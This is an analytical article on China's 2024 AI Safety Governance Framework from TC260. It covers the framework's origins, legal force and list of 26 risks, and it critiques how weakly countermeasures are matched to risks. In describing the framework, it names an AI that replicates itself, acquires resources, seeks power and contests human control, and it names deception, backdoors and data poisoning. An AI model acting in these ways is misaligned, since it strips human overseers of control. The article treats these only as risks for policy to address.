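# China's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (TC260, September 2024)

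## What is the framework, who issued it, and what force does it have?

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is a Chinese guidance document on AI risks. It lists 26 risks, from biased outputs and data leaks to help with weapons of mass destruction and AI that tries to seize control from humans. It sets out technical measures and government policies to address them, along with advice for developers, companies and users. It is not a law, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. But TC260, the committee that wrote it, also writes the safety tests that Chinese chatbots face before public release, so its view of AI risks has some influence.

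TC260 (the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024 at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). An official English translation came out alongside the Chinese text. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025.

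The framework has an English translation but was released during a domestic awareness week, so it is unclear whether its intended audience is foreign or Chinese. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis of version 2.0 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged the audience to be mainly Chinese, partly because the first version had already led to new Chinese standards. That evidence was not available in September 2024, when TC260's stated aim was to build consensus among governments, companies, research institutes and others around the world. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, took that aim at face value. Its *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* described a "toolbox" well suited to adoption abroad.

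### TC260 and its regulator

TC260 dates from April 2002, according to *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*, a database entry by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The entry's title appears to be the committee's older name. TC260's documents are written collectively, and the drafters of one published in February 2024 included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, the start-up Zhipu AI, Tsinghua University and the national computer emergency response centre.

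Accounts differ on which agency TC260 belongs to. Xinhua reported that the Standardization Administration, the government's general standards agency, formed it. Sheehan and Singer place it under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which they call the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and say the CAC guided the framework project. Both accounts can be true, since the first describes who formally set up the committee and the second describes who runs it. The chairman's other job also suggests that the CAC is in charge. SESEC (2024) recorded Wang Jingtao addressing the committee in December 2024 as both its chairman and a deputy head of the CAC, and he still held both posts in March 2026, according to an agenda from SESEC (2026). So although the framework is formally the work of a technical committee, the regulator that writes most of China's binding AI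 rules backed it.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title contains the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, working on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), took "safety" to mean preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and "security" to mean preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. They chose "safety" for that title, although TC260's own English version used "security". Six months later TC260 chose "safety" for the framework, but Xinhua wrote of "security governance", and Qiu (2024), in *Governance framework promotes AI security*, a report for the state-run *China Daily*, called it the "AI Security Governance Framework".

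In English, "AI safety" often suggests extreme risks from very capable systems. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, warned that the Chinese term, *anquan*, can also cover the cybersecurity of AI models and the control of politically sensitive content. The framework is just as broad, and only a few of the risks it lists are catastrophic. It includes AI escaping human control, but also harm to "ideological security" and foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips.

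### Where the framework came from

TC260 writes in the opening paragraph that it drew up the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for all countries. It names no other source for the project. Xi Jinping announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

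The link between the initiative and the framework is unusually well documented. At TC260's standards week in early November 2023, Gao Lin, who directs the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, proposed using the initiative to guide standards development, SESEC reported. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024), a regulatory news report published ten months later on the day of the framework's release, says Gao ranked the framework among the year's "landmark achievements" in AI governance and credited it with refining the initiative's ideas.

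A comparison of the texts supports him. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in the full English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, already includes testing AI by risk level, "tiered and category-based management", open-source sharing of AI technology and a UN body for AI governance. The framework repeats all of these, often in the same words. It also repeats the complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which explains why export restrictions are on a list of safety risks. TC260 added detail and instructions for people who build, sell and use AI, whereas Xi's initiative is addressed mainly to states.

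The initiative asks research and development entities to ensure that "AI always remains under human control". The framework's nearest equivalent is in its advice to users in key sectors, such as government departments and operators of critical infrastructure, while its advice to developers contains no such line.

Sheehan's article helps explain why a cybersecurity committee would write about AI seizing power, which the initiative does not explain. He published it on 27 August 2024, thirteen days before the framework came out, so it describes the climate in which TC260 was working, not the framework itself.

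According to Sheehan, concern began with scientists. In 2021 Wen Gao, the head of a major Chinese AI laboratory and the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, co-authored a paper arguing that an artificial general intelligence able to improve itself repeatedly would lead to catastrophe unless people developed countermeasures. That September an expert committee of the science ministry included human control of AI among its ethical norms. These norms were non-binding guidance from one ministry. The CAC's first AI regulations followed over the next year and dealt with online content.

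The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the subject much more prominent. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of human extinction. Soon afterwards, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in Britain. In March 2024 Yao and other Chinese scientists met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI development. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing-based social enterprise, lists five: autonomous replication, power seeking, assistance with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. The framework, issued six months after the meeting, includes close counterparts to the first four. These worries were familiar in Beijing by then, though the overlap does not prove that TC260 borrowed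 from the scientists.

Sheehan was cautious about how much of this reflected the leadership's own convictions. He said Chinese academics sit on government advisory bodies and often have more say over policy than their American peers, so their worries can reach official documents. But he also said China had other reasons to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which imposed no new requirements and kept Beijing in international discussions. The leadership remained at least as worried about falling further behind the United States.

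The most authoritative signal came in July 2024 from the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy roughly once every five years. Half a sentence of its decision concerns AI safety. After promising to strengthen the cybersecurity system, the leadership undertakes to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause is in the section on national security, under public security governance, along with disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan inferred from this placement that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. He was confident that it did not mean AI-generated content, which the decision covers elsewhere. The follow-up documents were less clear. An official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for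 research into "frontier safety technology".

There is little evidence that the framework is the Party's response to its own call at the plenum, although TC260 published it less than eight weeks later. TC260 cites the initiative but never mentions the plenum, and Gao proposed building standards on the initiative eight months before the plenum decision. In early 2025, Concordia AI still described the implementation of the clause as the central open question in China's domestic AI governance.

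### Where it sits among China's AI rules

In a talk titled *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024), of Concordia AI, arranged Chinese AI policy in layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. This scheme helps show what the framework can and cannot do.

Statutes are the most binding instruments. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) identifies three as cornerstones: the Cybersecurity Law (2017), the Data Security Law (2021) and the Personal Information Protection Law (2021). China had no general AI law in September 2024. The government's legislative plan for that year described one as "under preparation", but an official of the national legislature signalled in July that progress would be incremental.

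Three regulations based on those statutes cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and other synthetic media, and, since 2023, generative AI services. The CAC led most of the work on them. The generative AI measures require anyone who offers a chatbot or image generator to the public to register it. Concordia AI describes a process much like licensing, in which the company tests its model against a bank of questions, regulators get access to the model before launch, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 systems.

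National standards come next, some mandatory and others voluntary. In September 2024 the most relevant ones for AI were still drafts. SESEC counted four open for public comment, on the security of generative AI services, data annotation, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content.

TC260's technical documents have even lower formal rank, but one from February 2024 has acquired practical force. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* was a stopgap meant to inform a later national standard. Companies follow it when they assess a model for registration, because a binding regulation needed a test and this was the one available. It names 31 risks, most of them to do with content, and sets some precise thresholds. For example, a company may not train on a data source if more than 5% of the material from it is "illegal and unhealthy information".

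A company breaks no rule by ignoring the framework, whereas skipping the February tests puts its registration at risk. DataGuidance's *China*, an overview for compliance lawyers, classes the framework as a general risk assessment with guidance for different roles, not as a law, regulation or national standard. Concordia AI likewise calls it "not a formal standard". The text nearly always uses "should" and specifies no enforcing body, deadline or penalty. TC260 does tell companies to obey the rules on cross-border data and export controls, but those rules would apply without the framework.

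Guidance of this kind can lead to firmer rules over time. SESEC expected new Chinese standards to follow the framework's basic elements within months. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research on a Chinese habit of "soft law first", in which binding rules follow looser ones, and notes that catastrophic AI risk has entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents. But parts of such a document may be dropped along the way, as had already happened in 2024. Under the February document, companies were to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, replicate itself or help to create biological or chemical weapons, though it included no concrete tests for them. Ng observed that these risks were missing from TC260's first draft of the corresponding national standard in May. They reappeared in September in the framework,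 which is not binding.

### Principles and layout

TC260 sets out four governance principles. The first is to be "inclusive and prudent", which means encouraging innovation while acting promptly against threats to national security, the public interest or individual rights. The second is to be agile, adjusting measures as risks change. The third is to combine technical safeguards with management and share responsibility among developers, service providers and users. The fourth is to be open to international cooperation. Before these principles, TC260 lists broader aims, which include both to "prioritize the innovative development of AI" and to take the prevention of safety risks as "the starting point and ultimate goal". It does not say what to do when these two aims conflict.

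The rest of the document is easy to find one's way around. After the principles in chapter 1 and a short outline in chapter 2, it runs as follows:

- Chapter 3 classifies the risks. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and application risks come from the way people use it.
- Chapter 4 gives technical countermeasures, under headings that mirror those of chapter 3.
- Chapter 5 proposes ten governance measures for government, industry and society together.
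- Chapter 6 has separate safety guidelines for model developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public.

A closing table lists each risk from chapter 3 beside the paragraphs of chapter 4 meant to address it, and matches groups of risks to the policies in chapter 5.

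## What risks does it name, and what does it set against each?

Version 1.0 names 26 risks, of which 13 are inherent risks and 13 are application risks. Chapter 4 offers 21 technical countermeasures, and the closing table matches them to the risks. Sheehan and Singer saw this pairing as the core of version 2.0, which kept the same design.

The table below condenses chapters 3 and 4 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

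| Group | Risks | Technical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | Opaque reasoning; bias; poor robustness; theft and tampering; hallucination; adversarial attack | Better explainability; secure development standards |
| Data | Unlawful collection or use; harmful or poisoned training data; poor annotation; leaks | Data and privacy rules; protection of intellectual property; no weapons data in training; tighter security for sensitive data; accurate and diverse data; compliance with cross-border and export rules |
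| AI systems | Flaws and backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure; supply-chain disruption | Disclosure and labelling; protection of platforms that host several models; reliable operation; supply-chain checks and repairs |
| Cyberspace | Harmful content; unlabelled content and faked identities; staff entering secrets into AI services; AI-assisted cyberattack; flaws passed on from foundation models | Protection of models from tampering; safeguards on sensitive data in outputs |
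| Real-world | Failures in sectors such as finance and transport; ordinary crime; weapons and cyber weapons | Limits on the scope of services; tracing of end use |
| Cognitive | "Information cocoons"; cognitive warfare | Detection of false outputs; curbs on profiling; research on detecting AI-generated content |
| Ethical | Discrimination and the "intelligence divide"; challenges to the social order; AI becoming uncontrollable | Checks against discrimination; emergency controls in key sectors |

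Many of the inherent risks are standard topics in computer security. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input slightly so that the model misreads it. In poisoning, an attacker plants false material in the training data. Training examples also need labels, a step called annotation. People usually do this work, and a model can learn their mistakes and prejudices. A backdoor is a weakness that someone deliberately hides in software and can trigger later.

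The application risks include "information cocoons", which form when a service shows people only what suits their existing tastes and opinions, and an "intelligence divide", which is a gap in AI between regions. In the entry on the social order, TC260 expects AI to change traditional views on employment, fertility and education, but does not say which changes would be harmful.

The line between the two classes is not always clear. The framework lists bias both as an inherent risk, where a model is flawed, and as an application risk, where people use AI to sort others by status or personality. It also lists AI escaping control as an application risk, but this might happen without anyone misusing the AI, so it would fit at least as well among the inherent risks. Later versions moved it to a third class.

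### Weapons and cyberattack

TC260 lists weapons risks under the misuse of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. It warns that AI could harm national, economic and public health security by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets.

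The most important term here is "non-experts", because a chatbot adds more to a person who has the motive but lacks the training than to a state weapons programme, which already has specialists. The four verbs also make the entry broad enough to cover a model that only helped someone buy ingredients.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds direct parallels between the risks TC260 names and those in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI that covers cyberattacks, help with weapons, and models that evade their developer's control. However, TC260 lists missiles where American and European rules usually list radiological weapons.

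### AI escaping human control

The last of the 26 risks is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". According to the official English version, there is a risk of AI acquiring outside resources on its own, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking external power and "attempting to seize control from humans".

The Chinese text is more guarded than the official translation. TC260 writes that the first four developments "cannot be ruled out" (不排除, *bu paichu*), and that they would bring with them the risk of a contest for control. The official translation presents all five together as a single risk. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), keeps "cannot be ruled out". It also has AI "competing with humans for control", which is closer to the Chinese verb than the official translation's "seize".

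The difference is modest, since neither version gives a probability. But readers of the English may think TC260 concluded that the risk exists, when the Chinese text only leaves that possibility open.

Loose translation seems a likelier explanation for this than diplomacy. Tsinghua CISS's bilingual *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) shows that the same Chinese phrase opens the corresponding passage of version 2.0, where the English again has only "may". Diplomacy is still possible, because the English is also milder than the Chinese where TC260 accuses foreign governments of disrupting supply chains. A text with more concern about AI and milder accusations might be better received abroad.

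Confusingly, the English phrase "loss of control" appears in a different entry of version 1.0, under real-world risks. This entry covers AI in sectors such as finance, energy and transport, with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as examples. TC260 says improper use or an outside attack may cause such a system to perform badly, stop working or suffer "loss of control", endangering life and property. The phrase would cover a car that swerves off the road after a hacker interferes with it, even though the car is not seeking power.

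The Chinese text uses different terms for the two cases. It calls the malfunctioning system 失控 (*shikong*), the everyday term for something out of control, and the future scenario 脱离控制 (*tuoli kongzhi*), "breaking away from control". Tsinghua CISS found no established definition of *shikong* for AI in Chinese writing, and distinguished two senses of the word. A system may fail to run as its rules or its users intend, or people may lose the ability to manage it. The malfunction fits the first sense and the future scenario the second, though one can lead to the other. The English text uses "loss of control" only for the malfunction.

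According to the Straits Times, this was the first Chinese AI safety framework to explicitly describe a future scenario in which humans lose control of AI. TC260 had already mentioned two elements of that scenario, deception and self-replication, in its February 2024 testing document. The framework added a sequence of events that ends with AI struggling with humans for power.

The framework does not explain how AI would escape human control. For example, it does not discuss whether a system might seek resources because they help with almost any goal its developers gave it. It includes self-awareness in the scenario, although AI could copy itself or acquire resources without it. Oddly, it lists the scenario under "ethical risks", possibly because the science ministry's expert committee had treated human control as a matter of ethics in 2021.

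### Content, ideology and cognitive warfare

Under cyberspace risks, TC260 first warns that AI-generated content can spread false information, bias and private data, and so threaten citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security". In Chinese politics, "ideological security" means protecting the Communist Party's official beliefs and its authority over public debate. So the entry covers ordinary misinformation, but it also makes political censorship part of AI safety.

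The law firm DLA Piper (2024), in *China releases AI safety governance framework*, went further, reading TC260 as encouraging companies to screen training data and outputs for anything inconsistent with socialist ideology. The framework never mentions socialism. The explicit duty to uphold "core socialist values" comes from the binding generative AI measures of 2023. A company with a public chatbot in China has to follow those measures anyway, so the distinction makes little practical difference to it.

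Cognitive warfare means attempts to shape what the people of another country believe. The framework's entry on it includes fake news, images, audio and video, as well as extremist propaganda and interference in other countries' affairs. It also mentions social media bots that gain "discourse power", the ability to set the terms of public debate.

Part of this entry comes from the Chinese text of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The initiative opposes using a technological lead in AI to manipulate public opinion and spread false information. It also condemns interference in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order, and harm to their sovereignty. TC260 repeats the wording on interference and sovereignty exactly, which probably explains why a Chinese committee wrote about damage to "other countries"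 when it presumably had damage to China in mind as well. The initiative is directed against whoever holds the technological lead, but TC260 left that out, so its entry applies to anyone with the tools to spread propaganda.

### Supply chains and "certain countries"

TC260 counts supply-chain disruption as an inherent risk of AI systems. The official English version warns that "certain countries may use unilateral coercive measures", such as export restrictions, to "maliciously disrupt" the global AI supply chain and cut off chips, software and tools. The Chinese version has no "may" and describes a few countries as already doing this. It also accuses them of exploiting "technological monopolies", which the English version translates as "technology barriers". TC260 names no country, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

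The supply-chain entry describes harm that foreign governments might do to China's AI industry, whereas the other entries describe harm that AI might cause, or flaws and attacks that might make it unreliable. A shortage of chips could interrupt a service that people depend on, but it does not make a model more dangerous. The entry makes more sense as a matter of economic and national security, which the word *anquan* also covers. TC260 does not object to export controls in general, since it tells companies to comply with them when they supply models abroad.

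### Matching remedies to risks

The closing table matches each risk to the numbered paragraphs in chapter 4 that address it. Some pairings are sensible. TC260 prescribes better explainability for opaque models, and compliance with data and privacy rules for unlawful data collection. The pairings for the gravest risks are much weaker, as three rows show.

TC260 sets one measure against the risk of **AI becoming uncontrollable**. It calls for efficient emergency controls on AI systems in key sectors, including government departments, critical information infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety and health (paragraph 4.2.4(b)).

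Such controls would help if an AI system in a power station stopped following instructions. But the risk in chapter 3 involves AI that copies itself and gathers resources elsewhere, so shutting down the copy in the power station would not stop the others. An experimental model in a company's laboratory may not be in a key sector, and this row contains no recommendation that its developer test whether it can replicate itself or resist being switched off.

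Emergency controls would suit the malfunctioning car or diagnostic tool much better. But the table lists only paragraph 4.2.2(b) against failures of that kind, and that paragraph is about tracing the end use of AI to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. It wouldn't help with a faulty car, and the listing may be a clerical error.

To counter weapons misuse, the framework says providers should limit a service to what its users need and remove features that people might abuse (4.2.2(a)). They should also get better at tracing what people ultimately use their systems for (4.2.2(b)).

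Limiting what a system will do is practical for a narrow product. A bank's customer-service assistant doesn't need to answer questions about nerve agents, so the bank can block them. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to limit because its users legitimately ask about chemistry, biology and almost everything else. Tracing end use resembles export control, in which a seller checks who the customer is and what the goods are for. It could work for a company that runs its own model and keeps records, but it fails once a developer releases a model for anyone to download and run privately.

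TC260 gives a more direct measure in paragraph 4.1.2(c), where it tells developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. The table lists this measure against data leakage and against harmful or poisoned training data, but not in the row on weapons, so a company using the table as a checklist for weapons risk would miss it. Unlike the other two measures, excluding the data would still have some effect after a developer had released a model to the public. The protection would be incomplete, though, because much of the relevant science is in ordinary textbooks.

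The framework's entry on AI-assisted cyberattack lists cracking passwords, writing malicious code, sending phishing emails and several other techniques. The countermeasure it gives is 4.2.1(a), a mechanism to protect the model from interference and tampering so that its outputs stay reliable. This doesn't address the risk of attackers using the model against other people, since a model can be reliable and still write convincing phishing emails on request.

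If "interference" is read generously to include users' attempts to get past a model's refusals, the measure would stop some attackers, but it would do nothing about a model that never refused. TC260 lists cyber weapons separately, alongside nuclear and biological weapons, and addresses them by limiting service scope and tracing end use. The automated search for vulnerabilities therefore appears in two entries, with a different remedy in each.

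The layout explains many of these gaps. TC260 gave each group of risks its own set of measures, and each row of the table lists only measures from its group's set. The exclusion of weapons data is in the section on data, so the table does not list it beside weapons misuse, which is in the section on real-world risks. Only two measures were available for the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable, and one of them concerns discrimination. Another column lists broad government policies, but it matches them to groups of risks rather than to individual risks.

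The measures for harmful content and supply chains also address only part of each risk. TC260 lists the anti-tampering measure for harmful content, but a model can produce falsehoods without anyone tampering with it. For supply-chain disruption, it recommends paying attention to supplier security and fixing vulnerabilities quickly, which helps with faulty components but not if suppliers refuse to sell chips.

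How much the framework's weak measures matter depends on what other rules cover the same risk. For content they matter little, because Chinese companies already had to pass detailed content tests before launching a public chatbot. No such tests covered self-replicating AI or help with weapons, so the framework's weak measures against those risks leave a gap.

### No levels, thresholds or ranking

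Chapter 3 does not estimate how likely any risk is, rate its severity or rank the risks by priority. AI that seizes control gets a single sentence, less than poor data annotation gets. Its place at the end of the list does not seem to reflect a ranking, since the weapons entry is in the middle. DLA Piper contrasted the framework, which sorts risks only by type, with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and sets requirements for each. Among its policies for government, TC260 did propose that China grade AI systems and register those above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but it gave no figure, and grades for risk came only in later versions.

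Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a *China Daily* report on version 2.0, called version 1.0 "a static list of risks". That is a fair description of chapter 3, although TC260 promised to keep updating its measures as AI changed.

The framework's omission of probabilities is understandable, because nobody in 2024 had a reliable estimate of the chance that AI would try to seize control, and a number from a standards committee would have looked more precise than it was. The framework could more easily have rated severity. China's disaster relief plan already has tiers for natural disasters, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* applies a comparable standard to AI, counting an event as a catastrophe if it would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

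The framework's most serious omission is that it sets no capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model's developer must take extra precautions. TC260 warns of AI that "greatly" reduces the skill needed to make a weapon, but a developer cannot tell from this whether its own model has reached that point, or what to do if it has.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. One red line is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents, which is very close to TC260's wording. Unlike TC260's framework, the Shanghai framework names tests for this risk, including WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which measures skill at biological research. A model that approaches a yellow line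 needs stronger safeguards and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face restrictions on further development or release.

TC260 had set numerical limits elsewhere, such as the 5% limit on harmful training material in its February document. It had no comparable limit for weapons or loss of control, where suitable tests were newer and harder to agree on.

Because the framework doesn't rank the risks, it is also hard to infer official priorities from the list. Sheehan and Singer called the Party's ranking of the risks a key open question even after version 2.0. They pointed out that controlling politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Those rules are better evidence of what Beijing cared about most in 2024 than the order or length of the entries in chapter 3.

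## What does it ask of government, companies and users, and what came of it?

Chapter 5 of the framework proposes ten governance measures, and chapter 6 gives 35 guidelines to the people who build, sell and use AI. TC260 phrases most of the measures as things "we should" do and never says which agency should do them. TC260 can write standards, but it cannot pass regulations, run a national register or negotiate with other governments.

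### The governance measures

Measure 5.1 would affect AI companies most. It proposes that China grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and test them according to their level of risk. It also proposes registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" have reached "a certain threshold", and systems in particular industries. Registered systems would need safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance.

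China already requires companies to register generative AI services they offer to the public, regardless of how powerful the model is. A threshold could also cover a very capable model that a company uses only in-house. TC260 gave no figure, and the reasoning part of the threshold would be hard to set. Regulators can count the computing operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses this measure, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Reasoning has no such unit, so regulators would have to choose a test and a cut-off score, and replace both as models improved.

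Measure 5.2 is about tracing AI systems and their outputs. Systems that serve the public would carry digital certificates that software can check. Outputs would carry explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are hidden in the file for software to read. TC260 wants these labels to cover where content was created, how it travelled and where it was distributed, so labelling a video would involve the platform that hosts it as well as the company whose model made it.

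Measure 5.7 calls for developers and service providers to share reports of vulnerabilities, threats and incidents, and for emergency plans and drills. TC260 does not define an AI safety incident. A hacked service would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a chatbot explaining how to make a poison would.

Measure 5.10 supports creating an AI governance institution within the United Nations. It also calls for cooperation through groups such as the G20 and BRICS, and for studying a possible "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries more of a voice. TC260 does not say who could join or what members would have to do.

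The other six measures are more general. TC260 wants clearer data protection rules for AI (5.3), standards for ethical review and better training data (5.4), and research on explainability (5.6). It also wants more safety specialists, including in brain-computer interfaces (5.8). Measure 5.9 covers public education, a channel for complaints about AI risks, and industry codes that go further than the law.

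Measure 5.5, on supply chains, promotes open-source AI and joint development of chips and software, which would make China less dependent on foreign suppliers. But open release makes it much harder to carry out measure 5.1, which calls for stronger control over what people use AI for.

### The guidelines, applied to a hospital

Chapter 6 has ten guidelines for developers, ten for service providers, nine for users in key sectors and six for the general public. Many, such as choosing strong passwords, would suit any software. The more specific ones are easier to judge with an example. Suppose a hospital buys a system that looks for tumours in lung scans, and the company selling it built it on another firm's model.

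TC260 asks the developer of the underlying model to check it for bias, for example by testing whether it misses more tumours in women than in men. Developers should define the aims and scope of their tests in advance, build varied test sets, and combine manual and automated testing, with simulations in an isolated environment. They should then write a detailed test report and propose improvements. They should also be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, which would help if an update made the scanner start missing small tumours.

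These are sensible engineering habits, but the guidelines leave out what should happen after a bad test result, and no result obliges a developer to delay a release. They also name no recipient for the test report, so the developer could keep it to itself. The developer only has to tell the provider and users about the product's scope, precautions and prohibited uses.

The service provider, which sells the system to the hospital, should make sure the hospital understands how accurate the system is, and be ready to explain decisions with serious consequences. It should check the developer's statement of responsibility so that a fault can be traced through every model in the product. It should also monitor risks in real time and maintain a minimum level of service during a fault or attack.

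The provider's most important duty is to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities "promptly" to the "competent authorities". TC260 sets no deadline and does not name the authorities. For a medical product, they might be the internet regulator, the health ministry or the medical devices regulator. The duty covers only incidents and vulnerabilities found while a system is in operation, so a developer that discovered a dangerous ability during testing would have no such duty to report it.

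The hospital counts as a user in a key sector because its work directly affects people's health. Before adopting the system, it should assess the long-term effects and grade the risks. It should then audit the system regularly and keep it "subject to human control". Doctors should not rely on it completely, and the hospital should record and analyse the cases in which they reject its findings. That record could reveal a fault early, for instance if doctors kept overruling the system on one type of scan. The hospital should also be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident, so it would need to keep enough radiologists who can read scans unaided.

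The framework offers the patient very little. Its six guidelines for the general public are meant for people who choose an AI product themselves. These users should pick reputable suppliers, read the terms, avoid entering sensitive information needlessly and guard children against excessive use. The patient did not choose the hospital's system, and chapter 6 gives the patient no right to know that the hospital used it or to challenge its finding. The closest thing to a remedy is the complaints channel in measure 5.9.

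None of the four groups has to follow these guidelines, but regulators could still use them informally. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview for the state broadcaster CCTV, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called version 3.0 of the framework a ruler against which regulators can measure a company. He added that voluntary compliance could win customers' trust.

### A plan for standards

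The most direct product of version 1.0 was a plan for further standards, the draft AI Safety Standards System V1.0, which TC260 published on 26 January 2025 and opened for comment until 21 February. According to SESEC (2025), the plan is meant to support the framework, and an annex matches standards to the framework's three groups of inherent risks and four groups of application risks.

However, much of the work in the plan began before the framework was released. TC260 had already published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, one technical document and three practical guides. It was also developing one mandatory standard, six more recommended ones and another guide. National standards usually take well over a year to write, so few of these can have begun in the four and a half months since the framework's release. In June 2024, the industry ministry (MIIT), the CAC and two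 other agencies had also made their own plan, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*. It set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026, with safety and governance as one of seven areas.

The framework gave TC260 a way to organise its standards and spot gaps, but it did not start the work on them. The plan for those standards may never have left the draft stage. The last step listed in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft "Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)"* (2025) is the end of the comment period.

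### Labels and generative AI services

Of the framework's proposals, labelling went furthest. Binding rules from the CAC and three other agencies took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard on how to apply the labels. The rules require both explicit and implicit labels, and they require platforms to check uploaded content for signs that it came from AI. These requirements are very close to what measure 5.2 proposed.

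The framework probably deserves less credit for China's labelling standards than Sheehan and Singer give it. They treat the standards as an early case of China putting the framework into effect, but a draft labelling standard was open for comment in the same month TC260 released the framework, so drafting must have started earlier. China's deepfake rules had also required some labels since January 2023. Measure 5.2 mostly described a policy the CAC was already making, although the proposed digital certificates were not part of the labelling rules and have no known successor.

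The same is true of the generative AI standards on service security, training data and data annotation, which were already in draft when the framework came out. The government finalised all three, including SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, in April 2025, and they took effect that November. The service security standard turned TC260's February 2024 testing document into a national standard.

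All three are formally voluntary, but companies that want to register a public chatbot have good reason to follow them. Companies had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing (2026), a business advisory publication.

### Grading by risk

The framework's influence is clearest in the grading of risks. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 had already called for testing by risk level, but it gave no method. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) notes that version 1.0 had only the concept of grading AI systems, while version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 asked organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading.

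The draft came out on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, a developer or operator first classifies an application by its setting, its task and the AI's capability and autonomy. For example, a system that advises a doctor on a diagnosis would count as "decision support", while one that adjusts a patient's drug dose by itself would count as "autonomous control". The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and assigns one of five levels. The strictest result applies to the whole application, so a diagnostic system with a low risk of leaking data but a major risk of injuring patients would be rated a major risk.

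The standard was still a draft in late 2026. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* (2026) both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments, and China Briefing calls the consultation unusually long. The year is probably a mistake, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft's release, a much more usual period.

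Even a final version would probably be voluntary, and a grade would not oblige a company to do anything unless regulators attached duties to the higher levels. China Briefing thinks they may do so, perhaps through stricter registration or licensing. It also expects state-owned companies to ask for compliance in their tenders before any law requires it.

More specific guidance for sectors is also being prepared. The Chinese news digest 每日新闻摘录 (2026) reported in *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* that TC260's working group on AI met on 18 July 2026 and voted on moving six technical documents to public comment. They cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. The health document could give a hospital much firmer advice than chapter 6 does, though it too would be guidance.

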